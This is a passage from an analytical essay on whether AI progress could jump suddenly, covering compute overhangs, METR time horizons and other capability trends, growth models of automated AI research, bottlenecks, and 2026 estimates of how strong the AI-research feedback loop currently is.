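The argument for a sudden jump depends on the hardware being available before the software, but AI has not developed that way recently. Companies buy chips because existing models already use them well, and many of the most important methods were of little use until developers could run them on large machines.

There is some room for a sudden jump in training compute, but not much. Even the tenfold gap between the largest supercomputers and the largest training runs equals less than a year and a half of ordinary growth in training compute.

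A second kind of overhang appears as soon as training ends, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and running it takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10¹¹ operations. The 4 × 10²⁵ operations used to train it could have produced 5 × 10¹³ tokens, enough to keep one copy writing ten tokens a second for about 160,000 years. If the training took three months, the same machine could run about 600,000 copies at once, though in practice it would run fewer, since chips work less efficiently when they generate text. The first model that could replace a good engineer could therefore replace a large number of them as soon as it was trained. But the slightly worse model before it could also run in many copies, which again favours Christiano's view, provided that the worse model is useful.

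The overhang would be far larger if someone discovered a method that needed only a small fraction of the computing used today. The efficient method could then use all the data centres built for the wasteful one, so every new data centre makes the possible jump larger. When a technology stands still for a century and then catches up with its old trend all at once, AI Impacts (2019) does not count this as a discontinuity. By the same rule, a jump in which software merely caught up with the hardware would not count, however much it surprised everyone.

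### The record since 2023

METR's time horizon is the AI measure closest to the task length used in the step arithmetic. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By February 2026 it had reached about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. Values above 16 hours are unreliable because METR has too few tasks that long.

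This trend is steep and has become steeper, and no single model stands far above it. But a trend this fast would hardly ever show a jump by AI Impacts' yardstick, which requires ten years of progress at once for even a moderate discontinuity. If the horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, or a factor of about 145,000. A model that could do an hour's work would have to be followed immediately by one that could do about 70 years of full-time work. A smaller jump could still upset the whole economy.

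The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, has also risen faster since 2024. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, reaching roughly 15 points a year. The pace has changed little since. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

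So the ECI shows a change of slope rather than a jump. Reasoning models appeared at about the right time to explain it, but faster-growing investment could have contributed too. As with Elo ratings, the size of the change depends partly on the scale, since nobody knows whether five points at the top of the index represent as much progress as five at the bottom.

Neither measure covers much ordinary office work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech, examined whether AI improves suddenly on one narrow set of tasks after another, like crashing waves, or gradually on nearly all tasks at once, like a rising tide. The researchers tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of work task from a US government list of occupations. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9, and an answer passed if it scored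 at least 7, meaning a manager would accept it without changes.

Whether progress comes in jumps depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If it falls steeply, as in the 50-step task, a small improvement takes a group of tasks from near-certain failure to near-certain success. The researchers found a gradual decline. When tasks took a person ten times longer, the models' success rate fell from 60 percent to only about 53 percent. When they analysed METR's data in the same way, the slope was four times as steep, and the same increase in length would lower success from 60 percent to 34 percent.

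The best models passed about 60 percent of 90-minute tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. This progress looks gradual rather than sudden, though quite fast. If it continues, the researchers expect pass rates of 88 to 97 percent on most of these tasks by 2030. They regard this as a fast scenario because computing may not keep growing at the same rate.

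The study also gives a doubling time of 2.7 months for the length of task that models can do at a given success rate. This is close to METR's 89 days, but the two figures mean very different things because doubling time depends on the slope of the success curve as well as the rate of improvement. It equals log₁₀ 2 × *b* / *d*, where *b*, the slope, is how much the log-odds of success fall when a task becomes ten times longer, and *d* is how much they rise each year. With the study's shallow slope of 0.27, a doubling every 2.7 months requires a rise of only about 0.36 a year. With METR's slope of about 1.08, the same yearly rise would produce a doubling every eleven months. Because a tiny improvement on a nearly flat curve greatly increases the task length, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

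It is less clear why the two slopes differ so much. METR mostly used programming and research tasks with definite right answers, where one mistake can ruin the result, while a manager may accept a report with minor faults. Each MIT task also had to fit into a single prompt, and the models could write at most 700 words in reply. An answer that short seems unlikely to replace a full week of work, so the longest tasks were probably easier than their durations suggest, which would flatten the curve. The researchers calculated that for errors in the reported durations to explain the gap, a typical duration would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5. They think the kind of task matters more. If so, progress may come as a sudden wave in some occupations and a gradual tide in others.

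The closest thing to a recent jump is the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. People can solve all of them. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5 percent, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September. These are the foundation's like-for-like results. On the same day, the same Astra model scored 99.9 percent, about 37 points higher, with different software around it, which included features designed by OpenAI to manage which information stays available to the model.

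The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is not a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, because the test is less than six months old and has no earlier trend to depart from. Test designers also choose problems that current models fail, so scores start near zero and any improvement may look dramatic. Still, someone who followed only this test would have seen AI go from nearly complete failure to solving most of the puzzles within half a year. Over the same months, the ECI kept rising at about the same pace as it had since 2024.

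## What happens when machines improve machines

So far, people have done most of the work of improving computers and AI. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) worked out what might happen if AI took over the research that makes computers faster and cheaper. Ord gives the simplest version, the speed explosion that Chalmers described. In this scenario, each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes two years, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

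Small changes to the assumptions give very different results. For example, each doubling might take at least three months, because someone has to build and test the new chips. Or each doubling might need three times as much research as the last, while the researchers only get twice as fast.

| Doubling | No limits | Three-month minimum | Research three times harder each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
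| 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3 | 6 months | 6 months | 4.5 years |
| 4 | 3 months | 3 months | 6.8 years |
| 5 | 6 weeks | 3 months | 10 years |
| 6 | 3 weeks | 3 months | 15 years |
| First ten together | Just under 4 years | 5.25 years | 227 years |

If each doubling of computing speed takes at least three months, growth settles at four doublings a year. Speed then grows 16-fold a year, compared with 1.4-fold when humans did the research, but it never becomes infinite.

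In the last column, machines do all the work and get better at it with every doubling, yet progress keeps slowing down because each doubling is three times as hard as the last. The machines still help, since researchers who stayed at their original speed would need 2, 6 and 18 years for the first three doublings. Progress would hold steady at two years per doubling if difficulty only doubled each time. A threefold increase is much steeper than the one Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured in the history of chips, where each doubling took only about 15 percent more researchers than the last.

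Solomonoff's own version also included human scientists and the cost of the machines. Let *c* be the size of the research community, with the human part equal to 1, and let *x* be the computing that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. Then:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *ac*

Spending at a rate *R* adds machine researchers, and adds them faster as computing gets cheaper. Computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff chose the constant of proportionality, *a*, so that human researchers alone would halve the cost of computing every four years.

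If a year's budget at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community (*R* = 1), *c* becomes infinite in less than five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Cutting the budget by 99 percent therefore delays this by only about 17 years, because prices keep falling.

Solomonoff guessed that in 1985 the hardware to match a human brain cost about $10 million. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. He expected the cost to fall to $100 million in forty years. Someone who then spent $10 million a year would reach the infinity point 11 years later.

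He did not take the infinity literally. The critical assumption was that costs would keep falling exponentially, which until then had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. But he thought it very likely that the research community could still grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

### The growth equation

Economists often describe this kind of feedback with a single equation:

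d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *A* is some measure of the AI's ability, *k* is a constant, and *r* is the strength of the feedback. When *A* doubles, yearly progress rises by a factor of 2^*r*, but the next doubling requires twice as much progress as the last, so it takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long. The table shows how *A* grows from a starting value of 1 if the first doubling takes two years in every case.

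| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | *A* after 4 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2× | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.41× | 3.3 | 9.4 | 52 |
| 0.9 | 1.07× | 3.8 | 21 | 1,500 |
| 1 | Same | 4 | 32 | 33,000 |
| 1.1 | 0.93× | 4.2 | 59 | Infinite just before year 30 |
| 1.5 | 0.71× | 5.8 | Infinite in year 7 | – |
| 2 | 0.5× | Infinite at year 4 | – | – |

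Growth is linear when *r* is 0 and exponential when *r* is exactly 1. The simplest version of Solomonoff's model has an *r* of 2, and the version in which research gets three times harder has an *r* of about 0.4.

Any value of *r* above 1 produces an infinity at a definite date. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) found that this date moves further into the future as *r* gets closer to 1, but remains finite as long as *r* is above 1. If *r* is 1.01 and the first doubling takes two years, the date is about 290 years away. Other limits would almost certainly stop the growth long before then.

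Growth can also be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. Suppose d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A* log *A*. Successive doublings then take times roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these fractions has no upper limit, so *A* never becomes infinite. Moravec noticed that if the logarithm is squared, *A* does become infinite in a finite time, because the doubling times then shrink roughly like 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, which have a finite sum.

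Ord suggests that such a logarithm might arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers, because each may become slightly more productive as the community grows and they can use each other's work. He adds that Kurzweil had also preferred this equation, since Kurzweil doubted that a finite world could contain infinite knowledge.

Chalmers warned that an explosion on one scale of intelligence may disappear on another, such as the logarithm of the first. Ord shows that this is true of some claims about growth but not others. If *A* grows as a double exponential, its logarithm grows only exponentially, so whether growth counts as "super-exponential" depends on the scale. But if *A* reaches infinity on a certain date, its logarithm reaches infinity on the same date.

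An infinite score also need not mean unlimited ability. A machine that never made a mistake on METR's tasks would have an infinite time horizon, but this would only mean that it always succeeded at that kind of work. It might still be bad at other things.

### What sets the exponent

To get from a general equation to AI, economists start with a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995:

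d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1 − β)

In this equation, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ reflects duplicated effort and is at most 1. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers achieve only 1.6 times as much, because some of them try the same things or get in each other's way. The exponent β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and technology doubles, its percentage growth rate with the same researchers falls to 71 percent of what it was.

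If the number of researchers is fixed, growth in this model is always slower than exponential. Jones attributed the long exponential rise of technology to population growth, which kept supplying more researchers.

AI changes the model because better technology can itself supply the researchers. Suppose AI does all the research, and let *A* be the efficiency with which it uses computing. The amount of AI labour is then the available computing *C* multiplied by *A*. Replacing *L* with *CA* gives:

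d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ *A*^λ *A*^(1 − β) = δ*C*^λ *A*^(1 + λ − β)

If *C* stays constant, this is the growth equation again, with *r* = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ > β, meaning the extra research from a larger AI workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, which are made-up values, then doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which gets 1.62 times as much done, while further progress becomes 1.41 times as hard. Each doubling then takes 13 percent less time than the last. With the values swapped, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last. So progress can slow even when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against Good, who thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

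They also break the feedback into separate links and multiply their strengths. Suppose that 1 percent better algorithms make AI 0.8 percent more capable, and that 1 percent more capable AI speeds up algorithm research by 0.5 percent. The loop through AI then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If β is 0.5, the direct effect of existing algorithms on new ones adds 1 − β = 0.5, for a total of 0.9. Progress slows down because the total is below 1. If the second link strengthened from 0.5 to 0.7, the total would rise to 1.06 and progress would accelerate.

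Since *A* stands for efficiency in this model, the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, because developers could also use the research to make AI more intelligent. But he says nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence.

The model also makes the questionable assumption that λ is constant, so each doubling of the workforce speeds up research by the same factor, however large the workforce already is. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. If a robot factory hired unlimited numbers of today's engineers, its productivity still would not double within ten minutes. The engineers have to find improvements, make them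 and test them, usually several times over, and some of these steps cannot start until others finish. A million AI researchers would face the same problem and would also have to avoid repeating each other's work.

Better tools can raise this ceiling. An accurate simulator, for example, would let the factory test many changes at once. Trammell argues that the outcome depends on how fast such tools improve. If they keep up with the growing AI workforce, the standard result holds. If they fall somewhat behind, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate only once.

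Machine researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share results instantly. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff expected a machine with *n* times the processing capacity to do much more than *n* times as much science, because its parts would communicate far better than separate people can. If he is right, λ could be above 1, at least for a while. Trammell accepts that switching from human to machine researchers could greatly improve coordination, but he expects this gain only once. Identical copies also tend to share blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

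### The length of a round

AI improves in rounds, although the growth equation treats improvement as continuous. Researchers have to design a new system, and often train it, before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because it has to travel through the air each time.

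He calls the time needed for one round the generation time, which is different from the doubling time. Suppose each round takes six months, and the first doubles the AI's ability, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight, and so on. By the tenth round, the doubling time has fallen from six months to 18 days, and ability has grown about 36-quadrillion-fold in five years. Ability is still finite, though, because there have been only ten rounds and each made a finite improvement. It will be finite on every later date too, however fast the improvements grow.

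Ability can therefore reach infinity in finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time. Ord proves that this requires exactly two things:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total.
- The improvements must add up to infinity.

For total improvement to become infinite in a finite time, each round can add the same amount as the last, or in some cases less, but the time per round has to approach zero quickly enough. If the first round takes 12 months and each later one is 10 percent shorter than the one before, infinitely many rounds take ten years. If the rounds instead take 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the number of the round), the first hundred take about five years and the first million about fourteen. The total time then grows without limit, so the machines never complete infinitely many rounds.

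The time between generations of improvement ranges from seconds to decades. An AI system can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but Ord expects this to soon stop helping if the model inside stays the same. Improving the main training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. Faster AI could shorten all of these times, but each probably has some minimum, which makes growth to infinity much less plausible than the growth equation suggests.

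### From human speed to machine speed

If the generation time has a minimum and each round improves the AI by a fixed percentage, Ord expects growth to pass through four phases:

1. Humans do the research, and ability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI does more and more of the work, so the rounds get shorter and growth accelerates.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
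4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose each round of improvement makes an AI 50 percent better and takes a year, so its ability grows 50 percent a year. Once the AI starts helping, the first round still takes a year, but each later round is 20 percent shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The first twelve of these rounds take about four years and eight months and raise ability about 130-fold. After that, rounds take a month each, so ability grows about 130-fold every year until something else stops it.

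In a takeoff like this, the acceleration is temporary. The machine-speed phase that follows is a steady exponential, as the gradualist expects, but it makes as much progress in one year as the human-speed phase would in twelve. How far it can go depends on its ceiling, which could differ from one explosion to another. Ord points out that people sometimes assume an explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then imagine an all-knowing or perfectly rational machine.

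### Bottlenecks

AI research consists of many tasks, and doing one extremely well does not always make up for doing another badly. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well two inputs can replace each other. If σ is 0, they are only useful in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is between 0 and 1, more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other, but output has a ceiling as long as either is fixed. If σ is above 1, output can keep growing without a ceiling even when one input is fixed, as long as the other keeps increasing.

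In Tadepalli's model, AI can do a share α of the research tasks and only humans can do the rest. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it move to the remaining tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, total research cannot exceed (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what the humans could do without AI, where σ is below 1 and measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and σ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times.

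The next table uses his formulas with σ at 0.5. Both AI labour and research output are multiples of the human team's.

| AI labour | Research output when AI can do 90% of tasks | Research output when AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 93 | 926 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 5,050 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 10,000 |

When AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, increasing AI labour from 1,000 to 10,000 raises output by only about 7 percent, because the 10 percent that humans must do limits output. But with AI labour of only 10, output is the same whether AI can do 90 or 99 percent of the tasks, because there isn't enough AI labour to make use of the wider ability.

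AI progress therefore has to increase the amount of AI labour and also reduce the share of tasks that only humans can do. If neither the number of people nor the amount of computing grows, Tadepalli finds that acceleration sustains itself only if both of these hold:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

A 1 percent improvement in technology increases AI labour by η percent and reduces the human-only share by μ percent. If η is 1, the first condition is again λ > β. With the earlier made-up values of 0.7 for λ and 0.5 for β, and with σ at 0.5, the second condition requires each doubling of technology to reduce the human-only share by at least 22 percent. Research never has to become fully automated, as long as the human-only share keeps shrinking fast enough.

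Computing can also be a bottleneck, even if AI can completely replace human researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models research as a combination of thinking and the computing used for experiments. If both count equally, σ is 0.5 and the amount of computing is fixed, an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would only double research output. Cunningham and colleagues add that training data could also run short.

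Economists disagree about how much bottlenecks matter for growth in the wider economy. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls them weak links. Computers invert matrices very quickly, for example, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of these links. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) also argues that weak links would moderate an explosion in growth.

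Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, give less weight to bottlenecks. They include feedback between fields of research and from the economy, since higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to an infinity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this conclusion if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Jones also expects faster growth once automation has gone far enough, so the disagreement is largely about how quickly AI will take over the tasks it cannot yet do.

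### Feedback between laboratories

The improvement loop can run across several machines, or even several companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes it with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects. The number is above 1 when an improvement in AI leads to further improvements in the next development cycle that add up to more than the original. The effect then grows, whereas below 1 it dies out. If improvements become harder to make, the number can later fall back below 1, so an explosion may be real but short.

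Suppose an improvement at either of two rival laboratories leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement at the same laboratory and 0.5 times as much at the other, through published research, shared software and people who change jobs. Neither laboratory could sustain an explosion by itself, because 0.7 is less than 1. Together their reproduction number is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, so the feedback grows. AI progress would then accelerate across the industry without any one machine pulling away from the others, so step 3 of the quasi-god argument would hold but step 5 would fail.

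The length of the cycle also limits the speed. With a reproduction number of 1.2, the extra progress from feedback can grow at most 1.2-fold per cycle, however much money and computing power the laboratories add. If a cycle takes six months, the limit is 1.44-fold a year. To go faster, the laboratories would have to shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

### Why past growth cannot settle the question

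An explosion in computing power may look like ordinary exponential growth until shortly before it happens. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models a world in which humans keep improving computers at a steady pace, while computers contribute in proportion to their own power. If humans alone would double computing power every two years, then ten years before it becomes infinite in the model, it is growing only 3 percent faster than it would with humans alone. Four years before, it is growing a third faster, and one year before, 3.4 times as fast. An observer with rough data would see normal exponential growth for most of that decade.

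The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. In the example with twelve accelerating rounds, progress would reach infinity after five years if the rounds could keep getting shorter. The one-month minimum prevents this, but it has no effect for the first four years and eight months. During that time, nobody could tell from measurements of ability whether the minimum existed.

Real data are also too imprecise to show whether growth will lead to an infinity. When the first doubling takes two years, values of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 for *r* give growth of 3.8-fold, 4-fold and 4.2-fold after four years, yet only 1.1 leads to an infinity. Even a precise measurement would show only how strong the feedback was during the period measured, and the feedback could weaken or strengthen later. Ord concludes that an *r* above 1 over some range is evidence for an explosion and an *r* below 1 is evidence against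 it, but neither is proof.

A steepening curve does not prove that an explosion is coming. If an AI's ability grew 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, and the rate kept rising by 10 points a month, growth would be faster than exponential, but ability would never become infinite. Burtsev adds that progress can be fast without self-amplification, because developers spend more.

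The gradualist has good reason to reject a literal infinity, but AI could still improve very quickly without one. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast and then never speeds it up again. A decade of progress would still happen every year. He therefore wants more than ability scores. He suggests regulators could require the leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training, because these show how much faster the loop could still become.

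## How strong the feedback is today

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used public data to estimate whether the improvement loop is already strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating by itself. They multiply three numbers, and the product has to be above 1:

- The return to research is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. They assume that both triple every year, so the return is about 1.
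- The response of ability to efficiency is about 6.5. The ECI rises 6.5 points when efficiency grows 2.7-fold, or 4.5 points when efficiency doubles.
- The response of research to ability is the percentage by which one more ECI point raises research effort.

Nobody has measured the last of these properly, so the economists first work out how large it would have to be. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, the product of all three reaches 1 when an extra ECI point makes research about 15 percent more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the feedback to sustain itself, Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

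Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 percent per point. The strength of the feedback is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6.

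Feedback of 0.6 is too weak for an explosion, but it would still speed up progress. One doubling of efficiency would lead to another 0.6 of a doubling, which would lead to another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 doublings. If human effort and computing kept growing as before, software would eventually improve about two and a half times as fast as it would without AI's help.

### How far the estimate could be off

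The estimate of 0.6 changes a lot with small changes in the assumptions:

| Assumption | Gain in research per ECI point | Strength of the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold gain over 16 points | 9% | 0.6 |
| Twofold gain over 16 points | 4% | 0.3 |
| Fourfold gain for people, who make up a third of research effort | 3% | 0.2 |
| Fourfold gain, all of it in the last 8 points | 19% | 1.1 |
| Fourfold gain over 16 points, with efficiency growing tenfold a year | 9% | 1.2 |

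Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Making engineers four times as productive also wouldn't make research four times as productive, because research also needs computing power. The economists cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If people account for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain for them raises the total only about 1.6-fold.

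The survey and the ECI scores refer to different models. The engineers described their work around the time of Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

However, 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If AI gave researchers little help until halfway through the period, the recent gain could already be above the threshold.

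The estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year is harder to believe. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so effective compute would be growing 50-fold. With a response of 6.5, the best ECI score would then rise about 25 points a year, but it has risen about 15 or 16. Threefold growth in efficiency implies a rise of about 18 points, which is much closer.

Two other problems suggest the feedback is weaker than estimated. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year without a matching rise in efficiency, the return to research has fallen below 1. The economists also assume that a gain in efficiency raises ability as much as an equal gain in training compute. If many of the best methods work only at large scale, as Gundlach's experiments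 suggest, efficiency gains on a fixed amount of hardware would raise ability less.

METR found similar evidence when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending on AI and chips. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a labour cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, but it fits the idea that AI quickly finds the easy improvements and then gets stuck.

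Feedback above 1 might also produce only a short spurt. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI learns to make one stage ten times as efficient. The whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and it can't become more than twice as efficient until somebody improves the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might improve quickly at writing efficient software, where a computer can check the result, but much more slowly at work that is harder to measure. An explosion in the ability to optimize AI would then have a limited effect on the rest of the economy.

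### Whether thinking can replace computing

A laboratory with a million AI researchers would still have to run experiments, and the researchers would have to share the same chips. How much this slows them down depends on how well more careful thinking can replace experiments (the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing).

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, estimating wages, the number of employees, the rental price of computing, and the amount of computing used for research in each. They then looked at how the companies responded to prices. If wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using 2 percent more computing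 per employee, the elasticity is 2.

When they measured computing by the number of operations, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that thinking can easily replace computing. When they instead measured it by how many experiments the size of a leading model a company could run, the elasticity was −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow an elasticity below zero, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that thinking cannot replace experiments at all.

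The two estimates disagree because computing became cheaper while leading models became much larger. Suppose the price of an operation falls tenfold, but training a leading model takes a hundred times as many operations. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much. A company that spends more of its budget on computing seems to be replacing workers with something cheaper if one counts operations, but it is paying more for something it can't do without if one counts experiments.

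An elasticity below 1 would almost rule out an explosion through software alone, because a fixed supply of experiments would limit research output. Progress could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, and in that case human researchers would already have been enough to cause an explosion.

The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much computing for research as for training. That ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. Nobody knows whether the true ratio stayed constant over time. If it did, using the wrong ratio would not by itself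 spoil the estimates, but if it changed, the estimate based on full-size experiments could be badly wrong.

The disagreement also stems from different views about what researchers need to test. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that level. Whitfill and Wu reply that better algorithms improve the leading models by the same proportion, so the number of experiments researchers can run on leading models stays the same. Researchers could avoid the problem if small experiments reliably predicted the results of large ones. OpenAI did predict some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, but predicting how well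 a known method will scale is easier than discovering a new one.

### An explosion on the knife-edge

Tadepalli published a different estimate in October 2026. His two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration concern AI's efficiency and the share of tasks it can do. He expresses them as two returns, which must both be above 1.

The efficiency return compares how quickly the computing needed for the same AI work falls with how quickly research effort grows. He estimates that AI needs 2.5 times less computing each year to do the same work, while the staff of leading laboratories grows 2.4-fold. That gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

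Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how quickly AI takes over new tasks. He assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. He infers from how long people took to complete 96 of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. If people had to do 40 percent of the research before a doubling, they would have to do 16 percent after it. He attributes 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to better software, and gets a return of 3.45.

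Both figures are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the efficiency return runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and the one for the range of tasks from 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published estimates. Efficiency was the lower return in 80 percent of the draws. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

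The return for the range of tasks is probably less reliable than the simulation suggests. METR chose its tasks to test AI, so their lengths may not match how researchers spend their time. An AI model succeeds only half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, which is a generous standard for being able to do them. The simulation also leaves out the computing used for experiments, so it can't be used to answer the objection that AI researchers would run short of chips.

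Tadepalli's result is compatible with the 0.6 from Cunningham and colleagues. Both put the return to research at about 1 but apply it to different situations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling AI's efficiency today raises research effort by about half, because people and experiments still limit it. Tadepalli considers the case where AI takes over nearly all the work, so that doubling its efficiency would almost double research effort. The feedback could therefore be too weak now and become strong enough later.

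### Forecasts of a software explosion

Forethought's report on automated AI research, written by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts after this transition. They suppose that AI can do everything AI researchers do, and that the amount of computing then stays fixed. The important number is again the return to research, *r*, the number of times software improves twofold for each doubling of all the research done so far. They collected estimates from several fields:

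| Field | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimization | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logical puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 |

Most of these are above 1, but none concerns large language models. Eth and Davidson thought the true value for AI could be even higher, because the estimates mostly leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training run. Their best guess was between about 1 and 4, which they then lowered to between about 0.5 and 2 because the researchers in the historical data had more computing power every year. The reduction is a judgement rather than a measurement, and whether an explosion follows depends largely on it.

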